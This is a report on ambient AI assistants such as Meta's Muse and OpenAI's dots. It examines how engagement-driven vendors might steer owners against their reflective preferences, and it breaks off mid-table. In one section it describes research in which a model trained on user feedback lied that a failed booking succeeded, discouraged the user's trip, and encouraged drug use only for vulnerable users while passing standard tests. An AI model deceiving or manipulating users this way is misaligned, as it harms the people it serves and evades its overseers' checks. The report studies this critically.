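# When ambient AI assistants optimize engagement against what their owners would want on reflection

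## What is an ambient assistant, and whom does it serve?

An ambient assistant is an AI assistant that is always available, keeps a memory of its owner, starts interactions itself and can act on the owner's behalf. The owner is the person the assistant ought to serve, whether or not that person pays for it. The vendor is the company that trains, configures or operates the assistant and earns money from it. An owner has less control over an assistant than over a car, because the software usually runs on the vendor's computers and the vendor can change how it behaves overnight.

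Apple's "Knowledge Navigator", a concept video about a software assistant, is almost forty years old (Siegler, *The AI Assistant Wars*, 2026), but assistants with all four features reached a mass public largely in the second half of 2026. Companies present them as the step after chatbots. A chatbot answers questions and retrieves information, while an agent can complete a task. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that helps to word an email, whereas an agent could in theory read a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

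### Muse

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched its AI assistant Muse on September 8, 2026, for adults in the United States. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. Each owner's copy runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer on Meta's servers that also holds the owner's data. Albergotti (2026), in *Meta launches Muse AI assistant*, likens it to a computer that can connect to and control a person's email, calendar or health information. The owner chooses which apps to connect and how much access to give, such as whether Muse may send email or only read it. Muse can open a browser, fill out forms, negotiate a bill and pay through Link, a payment service from Stripe.

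Much of this happens without a request. *Introducing Muse*, Meta's launch announcement, describes an assistant that makes suggestions unprompted and acts on details its owner mentioned only once. It can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, propose a menu for a dinner party, and account for the guests' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. It keeps working after the owner closes the app, and gets in touch when something changes or when it needs approval. One sample message in Meta's promotional artwork reads, "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" A parent who had forgotten the date would be grateful for the reminder, but the message is also a sales prompt and might lead someone to buy costumes they had no thought of buying.

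Meta built many controls into Muse. Muse asks before it sends an email or makes a purchase, and a separate program, Sentinel, checks everything it tries to send to the internet. Owners can review a full record of what Muse has done and plans to do, and can tell it to forget specific things. These controls guard against theft, error and actions the owner never authorized, but they have much less effect on what Muse suggests. The owner who taps "yes" to the costumes has authorized the purchase, but Muse suggested it.

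### What each feature adds

An assistant that is always present lets its vendor choose when to influence its owner. A shopping website can influence people only while they are visiting it, but an assistant in a messaging app, such as the one Meta also plans to bring to its AI glasses, is available throughout the day, including when its owner is tired or lonely and decides differently than at noon.

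Memory gives an ambient assistant knowledge of one person. Websites have long tracked clicks, so this is partly a difference of degree, but an ambient assistant can draw on what its owner has said in conversation as well as on mail and appointments. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026) describes the company's assistant as learning more about its owner's preferences and way of thinking the longer the two work together. The same record that lets an assistant pick a restaurant its owner will like could also show which arguments the owner tends to give in to.

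The largest change may be that the assistant can start the conversation. Someone who opens a chatbot has already decided that there is something to ask, but when the assistant goes first, the vendor's system picks both the subject and the time. Phone apps have sent notifications for years, but an assistant can write each one for a single reader and then answer the reader's replies. Starting conversations is also much of what makes these products useful. Siegler argues that earlier assistants left people facing a blank page, unsure what to ask for, and that assistants which speak first get around the problem. In *Dots opens up*, the reporter Sabrina Ortiz (2026), who had been a skeptic, describes setting up OpenAI's assistant, typing in nothing further, and receiving notifications that "honestly amazed" her.

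When an assistant acts for its owner, it saves the owner work but also removes some chances to reconsider. A person who shops on a website sees a page of options, compares a few and types in a card number. An assistant can do all of that and come back with one pair of headphones to approve. The owner still decides whether to buy that pair, but never sees the forty others the assistant discarded. The approval step may also shrink. Steele reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) that OpenAI currently has users confirm each purchase with a face or fingerprint check, but expects them to delegate more over time.

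### The rivals in late 2026

OpenAI launched its assistants, which it calls dots, on September 29. In *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, Fried (2026) presents them as an answer to Muse, aimed at first at high-end subscribers. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and works around the clock. On December 2 the company extended dots to ChatGPT Plus, its cheaper subscription, and promised in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* that they would "find ways to help before you ask". A few weeks earlier it had introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets a dot pay without access to the owner's card details (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026).

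Google's equivalent is a task mode inside its Gemini app, which has more than a billion monthly users. On November 17, Woodward announced in *Put Gemini to work for you* (2026) that the mode, previously limited to paying subscribers, was now free in six countries. Rijo reports in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* (2026) that in the United States, Gemini can now also phone businesses (in all but five states), pay by card and act on emails that the owner forwards. Google concedes that it still makes mistakes and sometimes leaves the final click to the owner.

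Amazon ties its assistants to its retail business. Its general assistant, Alexa+, is free for Prime members and works on Echo devices, on tablets, in an app and on the web, according to *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (Hively, 2026). A second assistant works inside Amazon's store. It launched in France in November, and *Amazon a lancé Alexa pour vos Achats en France* (Boero, 2026) describes it as free to every signed-in customer and able to compare products, track prices and learn the customer's habits over time. The Canadian version can also help fill the cart and buy essentials, according to MobileSyrup's *Amazon brings agentic shopping to Canada* (2026).

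Apple installs Siri on practically every device it sells, an advantage its competitors would want badly, but Siri lacks many of the other features of an ambient assistant. Fried judged in September that Apple's AI was not really at the agent stage. In October, Siegler thought the new Siri was an improvement but still fell short of Muse and dots.

### How a vendor earns from an assistant

There are five main ways, and a vendor can combine them.

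- Subscription. Muse has a free tier, which Meta says covers "most of what people need", and paid plans at $20 and $100 a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. Of the five, this source of income probably ties the vendor most closely to the owner's satisfaction. The tie is loose all the same, because the vendor earns from renewal, and people also renew out of habit, or because teaching a new assistant everything the old one knew is a chore.

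- Advertising. An advertiser could pay for a mention in the conversation, or for ads elsewhere that draw on what the owner told the assistant. Meta says that Muse contains no advertising and that it does not share conversations, or the data on the owner's virtual machine, with its ad systems. Constantin calls this a policy rather than a property of the system, at least until Meta ships a promised version encrypted with a key that only the owner holds.

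- Commission. A vendor whose assistant completes purchases could take a cut from the seller. It would then gain when the owner buys rather than waits, and gain most when the owner buys from whichever seller pays the highest rate. Meta's announcement names the payment services that Muse uses and contains nothing about a commission.

- Sales of the vendor's own products. Amazon is the plain case, since its shopping assistant works inside Amazon's own store. Siegler notes that Amazon has been blocking other companies' agents, Muse among them. Whatever its reasons, a retailer has an obvious stake in whose assistant the shopper brings along.

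- Data. Conversations are useful for training the next model. Muse owners can opt out of this, which implies that Meta may train on the conversations of owners who do nothing.

Some vendors have reason to limit how much people use their assistants, because these systems are expensive to run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz that the company had first limited dots to its top plan partly because they need so much computing power. At the launch, OpenAI also lowered the usage caps for new customers of its $200-a-month plan. A vendor that charges a flat fee does best when customers keep paying but use the assistant little, while one that depends on advertising or commission has more reason to want long conversations and frequent purchases. The free assistants with the widest reach come from Meta and Google, which both earn most of their money from advertising. This explains why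 people ask whether the two companies will put ads in their assistants, though it doesn't show that either will.

### Bed by eleven

Suppose an owner wants to be asleep by eleven. At ten to eleven, the assistant sends a message about a trip they have been planning together. The owner replies, the conversation drifts from trains to hotels to an old friend who lives nearby, and the owner doesn't put the phone down until one o'clock. It is unclear whether the owner wanted to sleep or to keep talking.

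One possible answer comes from the vendor's logs, which show two extra hours and perhaps eighty messages. Measured use, such as minutes, messages, return visits or purchases, is called engagement when a company treats it as something to increase. Engagement is only a count, so inferring what the owner wanted from it requires what economists call revealed preference, which is what an observer concludes a person wants from their choices. The owner could have stopped at any minute after eleven and did not. On this reading, the owner preferred talking to sleeping, and an assistant that kept the conversation going was giving them what they wanted.

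The owner may well see it differently the next day. A reflective preference is what a person would want after informed and unhurried thought about their own choices. Suppose that by the weekend the owner is rested, remembers how the day after that conversation went, and wishes they had stopped at eleven and the assistant had not written at ten to. Then their choice that night conflicted with their reflective preference, even though the engagement figures went up.

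On reflection, the owner might still be glad to have broken the original plan. If the talk turned to a parent's illness, for example, they might gladly give up two hours' sleep for it again, and an assistant that had ended the conversation at eleven would have served them badly. The rule someone announced and what they went on to do are both evidence of what they would want on reflection, but neither is conclusive.

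The four features are not the problem either. With the same presence, memory and freedom to speak first, the assistant could have written at 10:50 p.m. that it was nearly bedtime and the hotels could wait until tomorrow. A vendor on a flat subscription would lose nothing by that message and would save the cost of eighty replies, while a vendor paid by the minute would lose two hours of revenue.

### The question

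The interests of an assistant's owner and its vendor usually don't conflict. In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request. The owner saves $300, and OpenAI has a subscriber with a good reason to stay. Siegler thinks saving people money is the kind of continuing usefulness that would keep them using these products. A vendor in a competitive market has strong reasons to build an assistant that people are glad to have.

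This report is concerned with cases where the vendor's interests conflict with the owner's, such as a purchase that earns the vendor a commission but that the owner would not have made with a clear head, or a conversation that increases usage but deprives the owner of a night's sleep. Steering here means moving a person's choice toward an option, whether openly or covertly and for good or ill, so a friendly reminder about bedtime also counts. The question is whether an ambient assistant can steer the owner into a choice that benefits the vendor but that the owner would reject on reflection, or change the owner's preferences over months of contact until the owner would no longer reject it. The second possibility is harder to detect, because an owner whose preferences had changed in this way could think the matter over at leisure and sincerely report that nothing was wrong.

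## What are reflective preferences, and how can they be measured?

Suppose an owner plans to be asleep by eleven but talks to the assistant until one. The owner wanted both things, at different times. Their reflective preference, which is what they would want after informed and unhurried thought, is supposed to settle which one counts. But "informed and unhurried thought" can mean several things, and an assistant trying to respect its owner's reflective preferences would need different evidence for each meaning.

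### What a person "really" wants

In a 1971 essay on free will, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt sorted desires by what they are about. Sider, in *Frankfurt’s Compatibilism*, defines a first-order desire as a desire to do a certain thing, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire. A second-order volition is a wish that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. Suppose that at midnight the owner wants to keep talking to the assistant and also wants to sleep. If they keep talking but wish that the desire to sleep would move them to act, they are acting against a second-order volition.

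This account captures the feeling of acting against oneself, but it doesn't require the person to know the facts. An owner could be happy to act on a desire for a vitamin pill that does nothing. It is also unclear why a desire about desires should take priority, since people can form it as hastily as any other. The philosopher Scanlon notes that Frankfurt addresses this problem in later articles, where his answer depends on which desires a person identifies with wholeheartedly.

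In "Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour" (1977), the economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's true preferences from the preferences they show in their behavior, which may rest on false beliefs, careless thinking or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones people would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a fit state of mind to choose.

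In Peter Railton's "Moral Realism" (1986), the test is what a fully informed self would want for the uninformed one. Railton imagines a traveler, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk without realizing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. What the informed self would want for the uninformed one can differ from what it would want for itself. For example, someone who knew every restaurant in town would not need a guide, but would still want their ignorant self to consult one.

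Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein brought a similar idea into public policy with their book *Nudge* (2008). They want whoever arranges people's options to make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if people would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Their standard example is a cafeteria director who must put some food at the front of the counter and knows that customers take more of whatever is there. The vendor of an ambient assistant is in much the same position, except that Thaler and Sunstein could assume the director meant well.

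### The missing inner chooser

All of these accounts assume that there is a preference for reflection to find. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that often there isn't. They criticize the practice of taking a person's inconsistent choices, removing the influence of known psychological quirks and treating what remains as the person's true preference. In their view, this pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists who use this picture assume that the inner agent is rational but never explain how it thinks.

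One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. The experimenters asked some students to choose between a mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked at what price they would sell it back. Both groups were deciding whether to take home a mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Psychologists can explain the gap by the fact that losing a mug weighs more on people than gaining one, but this does not show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

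A second experiment more closely resembles the owner's late night. Workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later, and those who picked in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to choose something unhealthy. The time of day when someone chooses is a poor reason to want a particular snack a week later. But this doesn't show that they truly wanted the healthy snack, and someone who says it does may just be favoring the choice they approve of.

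Thaler and Sunstein's own cafeteria example raises a problem for their view. In an earlier paper, they say that if the order of the food changes what customers take, the customers' true preferences "do not formally exist". If so, it is hard to see which of the customers' own judgments the cafeteria director could consult.

Infante and his co-authors accept that the objection has limits. Some energy suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. It is fair to call that a mistake, because almost everyone would rather pay less for the same electricity. An assistant that put its owner on a more expensive tariff to earn a commission would be working against the owner on any of these accounts.

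Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, had already proposed a method that needs no inner chooser. It uses only a person's choices and keeps the rankings that are consistent across them. One option is "unambiguously chosen" over another if the person never picks the other when the first is available. Suppose one person behaved like the median student in both mug groups. As either a chooser or a seller, they would pick the mug over $2 and $10 over the mug, so both rankings stand. Offered $5, they would take the money as a chooser but keep the mug as a seller, so the method doesn't rank the two. Under weak assumptions, the remaining rankings never form a cycle, so an economist can use them to judge whether someone is better off.

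Such a method would often leave an assistant with no answer, so Bernheim and Rangel allow refinements, which discard choices made under an identifiable error. For example, if an owner agreed to a price that the assistant quoted without the delivery fee, that agreement should not count. The refinement works well here because anyone can check the fee.

Purifying preferences works less well when the owner chooses sleep at noon and conversation at eleven at night. To discard the late choice, somebody has to classify tiredness or temptation as an error, which comes close to assuming that the noon choice was right. Infante and his co-authors dispute that assumption. A later paper, *The Econ within or the Econ above*, tries to defend purified preferences by appealing to structural rationality, roughly the coherence of a person's attitudes with one another. This defense doesn't require imagining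 a hidden agent who reasons flawlessly, but a person can often make their attitudes coherent in more than one way.

The objection is probably right that owners don't have a correct answer stored inside them for every choice, but reflection still has value. People disown some of their choices once they are rested and informed, and many do so consistently. It seems safest to treat a reflective preference as a pattern in what someone chooses and says under good conditions, and to accept that for some questions there will be no pattern. Researchers have looked for such patterns in four ways, mostly on social media because ambient assistants are new.

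### Limits people set for themselves

When people cap their own future use, the cap is better evidence of what they want on reflection than a complaint about screen time, because they choose it in advance, away from the temptation, and will have to live with it.

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults, recruited through Facebook and Instagram ads, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. A randomly chosen group could also set daily time limits on any app, effective the next day. Although they got no reward for using the limits, 78% of that group still had limits tight enough to restrict their use more than three weeks after the final survey. Over 12 weeks, the group spent 22 minutes a day (16%) less than the others on five social media apps and web browsers. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to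 keep the feature for three more weeks.

The researchers also paid some participants to cut their use, and part of the reduction lasted after the payments stopped, a sign of habit. Using both results in an economic model, they estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. That estimate depends on the model's assumptions. The 22-minute figure deserves more confidence because it comes from a direct comparison of randomly assigned groups, though it describes volunteers in the first months of the pandemic whom the researchers had guided through setting limits.

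Participants did not always keep to their limits. If the limits had been strictly applied to their earlier use, they would have cut it by 53 minutes a day. Use actually fell by less than half that, mainly because most participants could "snooze" a limit, some immediately and others after a wait of up to 20 minutes. Someone who snoozes a limit at midnight may be giving in to temptation or may have just received bad news from a friend, and the screen-time record looks the same in both cases. In a later policy paper, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) suggest that a short wait could help separate the two, since a temptation may fade in a few minutes while a real need will not.

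Limits also miss people who don't know that they have a problem. Participants without the limit feature kept underestimating their future use of the apps by about 4%, even after a reminder of their recent use. And time limits are a crude way to control an assistant, because an owner can cap conversation at an hour but would find it much harder to cap how often the assistant brings up a purchase.

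### Giving up the service

Harsanyi and Railton both ask what a person would want if they knew the facts. Someone who uses an assistant every day may not know what life without it is like, and deactivation trials let them find out.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users who were willing to stop using it for $40 a week. A random half gave up AI assistants for 14 days, and the rest for one day, so that everyone experienced quitting. A browser extension blocked the sites. Loneliness fell more in the two-week group, but the difference was small, at 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how much people typically differ). The two-week group also met more people in person, though the researchers found no significant change in emotional state.

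Most of these people used ChatGPT for work and errands, and 84% named productivity as their most frequent use, so few of them would have predicted the loneliness result. Some described asking family members for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking the AI as they would have before. About as many reported little or no change in their social lives as reported an improvement.

A person could learn that they are slightly less lonely without an assistant and still want it back, so outcomes alone don't establish preferences. What people did once they were free to return is better evidence, but it is mixed. Two weeks after the trial, the two-week group reported using AI less than the one-day group did. But among the 326 people who shared their usage records, there was no detectable difference between the two groups.

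The results also call for caution because about 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, against 14% of the two-week group, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed. The trial also excluded anyone who would not give up ChatGPT for $40 a week, and so left out the people who value it most. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of this kind, which has the same problem. Researchers paid nearly 20,000 Facebook users and over 15,000 Instagram users $25 a week to stay away for either six weeks or one. Emotional state improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, but the Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. Other phone apps took up most of the time freed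 from Facebook and all of the time freed from Instagram, so the trial mainly compared these two services with their substitutes.

Deactivation is also all or nothing. According to *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), most Facebook users who want to cut back have narrower aims, such as scrolling the newsfeed less while still posting in a university group. An assistant's owner may likewise want the refund requests and the grocery lists without the message at ten to eleven. A trial that removes all three can't show which one the owner would drop.

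### Ratings made afterwards

A simpler method is to show people what a system picked for them and ask whether they wanted it. Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each person, they collected the top ten tweets from Twitter's ranking, which was based on predictions of what the user would reply to, share or linger on. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They shuffled the two sets together and asked the person whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

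Twitter's internal experiments had shown that its ranking made people spend more time on the site. But people valued the tweets it picked only slightly more overall than tweets in date order, by 0.06 standard deviations. They valued the political tweets it picked less than those in date order, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the ones it picked were much angrier.

Next, the researchers re-sorted each person's tweets by that person's own ratings. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. If readers would stand by that choice after more thought, it is still a reflective preference. An assistant that follows its owner's reflective preferences will sometimes act on the owner's prejudices. Whether it should do so is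 a separate question from whether it has measured those preferences correctly.

For an assistant, the bigger weakness is that people rate one item at a time. The owner in the bedtime example might approve of each of the eighty messages and still regret the evening. People also give their ratings seconds after reading, with twenty tweets to get through, so the ratings are far from unhurried judgments.

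### Stated ideals

Researchers can also ask people directly what they would like to want. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked 898 people how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read each of 52 news articles. They used the answers to train two sets of models, one to predict a new person's actual preferences and the other to predict their ideal preferences. They then recommended one article to each of 6,488 new participants, chosen by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference or at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal picks differed.

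| | Actual-preference pick | Ideal-preference pick |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would pay for the service, per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

A company that counted clicks would choose the actual-preference system, even though its users felt worse served. Their response is encouraging for anyone who wants to build an assistant around people's ideals, but the study's design probably favored ideals somewhat. The researchers chose the ten articles partly because people's actual and ideal ratings of them differed widely. Participants didn't actually pay for anything, and they had to read whichever article was recommended. Outside the study, 60% of the people offered an ideal-preference article might never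 have opened it.

Asking people what they "ideally" want encourages them to give answers they would be proud of, and people tend to overstate their more virtuous wishes. The ideal-preference system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual-preference system was more likely to recommend a paternity scandal. The same pride that leads someone to say they ideally want to read about pensions may lead them to say they feel better off afterward, so the two answers support each other less than they seem to.

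The paternity scandal isn't necessarily a lapse either, since a person can think carefully about how to spend the half hour after dinner and choose gossip. In the limits experiment, 42% of participants said they used their phones the right amount, and most thought their phones made their lives better. Allcott and colleagues' policy paper distinguishes features it calls addictive, which people would rather not have if they chose in advance, from features so entertaining that people would happily plan for more of them. Both kinds increase the time spent. An assistant that assumed its owner wanted to avoid all entertainment would serve them about as badly as one that assumed they wanted everything they clicked on.

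### A measure an assistant could use

Unlike these studies, an assistant can ask the same person many times and under different conditions. For example, with the owner's consent, it could hold back the late messages on randomly chosen nights for a month, so that the owner experienced evenings with and without them. It could then ask about the evenings as a whole on a weekend morning, when the owner was rested. The wording would matter, because "Would you ideally have gone to bed?" leaves the owner much less room to endorse staying up than "Are you glad you stayed up?" does.

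The assistant could also offer quiet hours that the owner can override after a wait of a few minutes. An owner who turned them on and seldom overrode them would give better evidence of their reflective preferences than any survey answer. Both the question and the quiet hours should concern one specific behavior, since few owners want to give up the whole assistant. Preferences about purchases are easier to assess in one respect. Prices, fees and return policies are matters of fact, so the vendor can disregard any approval the owner gave based on wrong information without needing a theory of the owner's true self.

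These methods would not protect an owner whose sincere approval the assistant had produced, a problem that needs separate treatment. They would also leave some cases unresolved. For example, an owner might set quiet hours, override them every Thursday, and be glad about it on half of the following Saturdays. That owner's preference should be recorded as "unsettled", and the assistant should ask before it writes late at night, even if it predicts a long conversation from the logs.

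## Why can maximizing engagement work against the owner?

A vendor has a record of nearly everything people do with its assistant, but very few careful answers about what they would want on reflection, so its engineers have an obvious reason to rely on the record. This would do little harm if people kept talking only when the conversation was worth their time. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model what happens when people sometimes keep going on impulse. The company in their model wants its users to be better off, but it can observe only how long they stay, so it tries to make them stay longer.

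In their opening example, a party guest empties a bowl of potato chips without much thought, and the host, assuming the guest enjoyed them, refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would move the bowl. If it had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed the refill.

### Two selves in one session

The model divides a person into two decision-makers. "System 2" thinks ahead and decides whether to start a session, while "system 1" reacts to whatever is in front of it. After each item, which could be a video, a post or an assistant's message, system 1 responds first. If the item appeals to system 1, the person goes on to the next one automatically. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stop. Four quantities determine what happens:

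- p, or "moreishness", is the probability that an item draws the person on to the next one without a deliberate choice.
- q, or "span", is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still has a use for another.
- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested. After that, further items are worth nothing to it.
- W is what the person gives up with each item by not doing something else, such as sleeping.

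Suppose an owner wants a single message, the time of tomorrow's train, so that q = 0. Once the owner has asked, the first message is certain. A second follows with probability p and a third with probability p², so the expected session length is 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p) messages. That is two messages when p = 0.5 and ten when p = 0.9. Neither v nor W appears in the formula, so nobody could work out what the messages were worth from the length of the session.

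An owner who wants more than one message goes through two phases. The first lasts as long as system 2 is interested, which is 1/(1 − q) messages on average, and each of them brings a net gain of v − W. In the second phase, system 2 has had enough but system 1 carries on for another p/(1 − p) messages on average, and each of those costs the owner W. Adding the phases together gives:

Expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

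Expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table applies these formulas to an owner for whom a useful message is worth 3 and the time it takes is worth 1.

| Span (q) | Moreishness (p) | Expected messages | Net value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 16 |

Two of these sessions have 14 messages each, but the first is worth 16 to the owner and the second is worth 1. A vendor that looked only at session length would rate them equally, and well above the five-message session, which is worth less to the owner than the first but much more than the second.

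If the vendor holds q at 0.8 and keeps raising p, the user's net value falls to zero at p = 10/11, or about 0.91, when the average session is 15 messages long. Beyond that point, system 2 foresees that a session would have negative net value and refuses to start one. The vendor would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero as its most active users quit "cold turkey". Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the setting that maximizes engagement always leaves the user with a net value of zero.

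### When more engagement is better

Longer sessions are a good sign when they happen because the assistant can help with more things or is more useful. An assistant that becomes better at planning trips will probably get more messages about trips, and its owner will be glad to send them.

Moreishness isn't always bad either, because whatever makes a message hard to resist may also make it more enjoyable. Suppose that, in the example above, the value of a message rises from 3 toward 4 as p rises from 0 toward 1. Engagement and the session's value to the owner then rise together until p reaches about 0.55, where the owner is best off. Beyond that, engagement keeps rising while the session's value falls, until at a p of about 0.94 the average session is nearly 20 messages long and is worth nothing to the owner.

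Kleinberg and colleagues show that whenever the most engaging content differs from the most valuable, the engaging content is more moreish, or has more span but less value per item, or both. A long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done is an example of more span with less value per item. An assistant could do the same without appealing to impulse, for example by spreading a recipe over twelve messages. Maximizing engagement comes close to maximizing welfare if none of the content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. An assistant that only files expense claims might meet those conditions, but one that chats about anything at all hours almost certainly would not.

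The model also extends to menus. Having to choose interrupts system 1, but each option is another chance to catch its attention. If each suggested reply has a 20% chance of doing so, a row of five has a 67% chance. More options also help system 2 find something worthwhile, so the best number is seldom obvious. In the paper's calculations, the number that maximizes engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, although it is lower in one constructed case.

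The model assumes, optimistically, that people can predict how a typical session will turn out. Real owners may underestimate how long they will stay, as the participants in the time-limit experiment did, and so keep returning to sessions that leave them worse off. The model also leaves out habit and treats system 2's preferences as the real ones, an assumption that Infante and his co-authors would dispute. These limitations don't make session length a reliable measure of welfare, because some impulsive continuation is enough to break the link between the two.

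### Training the algorithm or giving in to it

An owner who dislikes what an assistant offers could try to teach it by ignoring the offers. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines how far ahead a person must plan for this to be worthwhile. In the model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item and system 1 determines for how long. An algorithm that maximizes engagement chooses between a tempting item, which holds everyone's attention longer, and an item this user finds more rewarding.

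If the user accepts the tempting item, the algorithm will keep offering it. If the user turns it down, they get nothing this time, but the algorithm learns what kind of user it is dealing with and offers the rewarding item from then on. The sacrifice pays off only for someone who cares enough about later interactions. Write r(a) for the reward from the tempting item and r(b) for the reward from the better one. The user's planning horizon, measured in interactions, must then exceed

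r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)).

If the better item is worth 10 and the tempting one 8, the user must look more than five interactions ahead to resist it. If the tempting item is worth 9.5, the user must look more than 20 ahead. An owner is therefore most likely to give in when the tempting option is almost as good, and the small loss then recurs every time. Shirali describes such users as aligned to the algorithm's objective, meaning that they go along with what it offers. His model keeps their underlying interests fixed, which leaves open whether an assistant could change them.

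The threshold applies when other users' habits lead the algorithm to usually offer the tempting item. If enough people share the owner's interests and would refuse that item, the algorithm offers the better one from the start. Shirali also finds that a signal that takes slight effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, shortens the required horizon. For example, if the rewards are 10 and 8, the tempting item holds attention for twice as long, and the click reduces the user's reward by 1, the threshold falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. It falls because the user can show their interests without giving up the tempting item entirely.

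One of Shirali's examples is a chatbot that charges by the call. A student may benefit from a long conversation, while an engineer who wants a quick answer does not. Another is a therapy chatbot whose emotionally validating replies prolong conversations but delay progress. In both cases, Shirali assumes that the user knows which option is more rewarding and that the algorithm has already learned how users behave. An owner who still had to find out which option is more rewarding, while the vendor's system was still learning how users behave, would presumably need more patience.

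Owners of ambient assistants have an advantage over people scrolling through videos, because they can say, "Don't message me after ten." That is easier than showing the preference by ignoring messages for weeks. But it works only if the vendor's system treats the sentence as an instruction, rather than as data to weigh against the nights when the owner replied.

### How the objective gets in: training rewards

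The company's objective is given in both models. It can enter a real assistant through training rewards, the instructions that accompany each conversation, the tools and partners the vendor connects, and the rules for sending notifications.

Training is the hardest of these for an outsider to inspect. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's responses and adjust the model to make high-scoring ones more likely. If the score includes users' approval, the model will tend to do whatever earns approval, including things the developers never intended.

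Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a language model is trained on user feedback. They started with a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave its replies a thumbs up or down. The researchers repeatedly retrained the model on those ratings and collected new conversations, and harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds.

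In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed with an error the user could not see. Users tended to react badly when the assistant admitted the failure. After training, it often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users described a temptation such as drug use and rewarded the assistant for supporting it, so it learned to encourage them.

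The researchers then changed the temptation setting so that only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice. An ambient assistant's memory could contain the same kind of clues. A vendor that checked average behavior would easily miss the problem. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference from the original model.

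Adding conventional safety data did little to prevent the behavior, even when it made up three-quarters of the training material. Using another AI model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting it led to subtler attempts to discourage the user instead of outright lies.

These experiments used no real people, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic. Training over conversations of up to ten steps did not produce significantly more harm, apparently because the training was unstable. The results show that ordinary training on approval can produce targeted manipulation when some users reward it, but not how many real users would reward it.

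### Real users and heart emojis

Several months later, in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) reported the results of training on feedback from the public. They used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot, partly because it correlated with retention. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback rose by ten percentage points, the odds that the person would still be active in the second week were 8% higher.

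Researchers trained one version of a model with a moderate weight on predicted hearts and another with a heavy weight, then compared both with a version trained without that signal. Each version answered at least a million real prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | +9.7% | −4% |
| Heavy | +28% | −16% |

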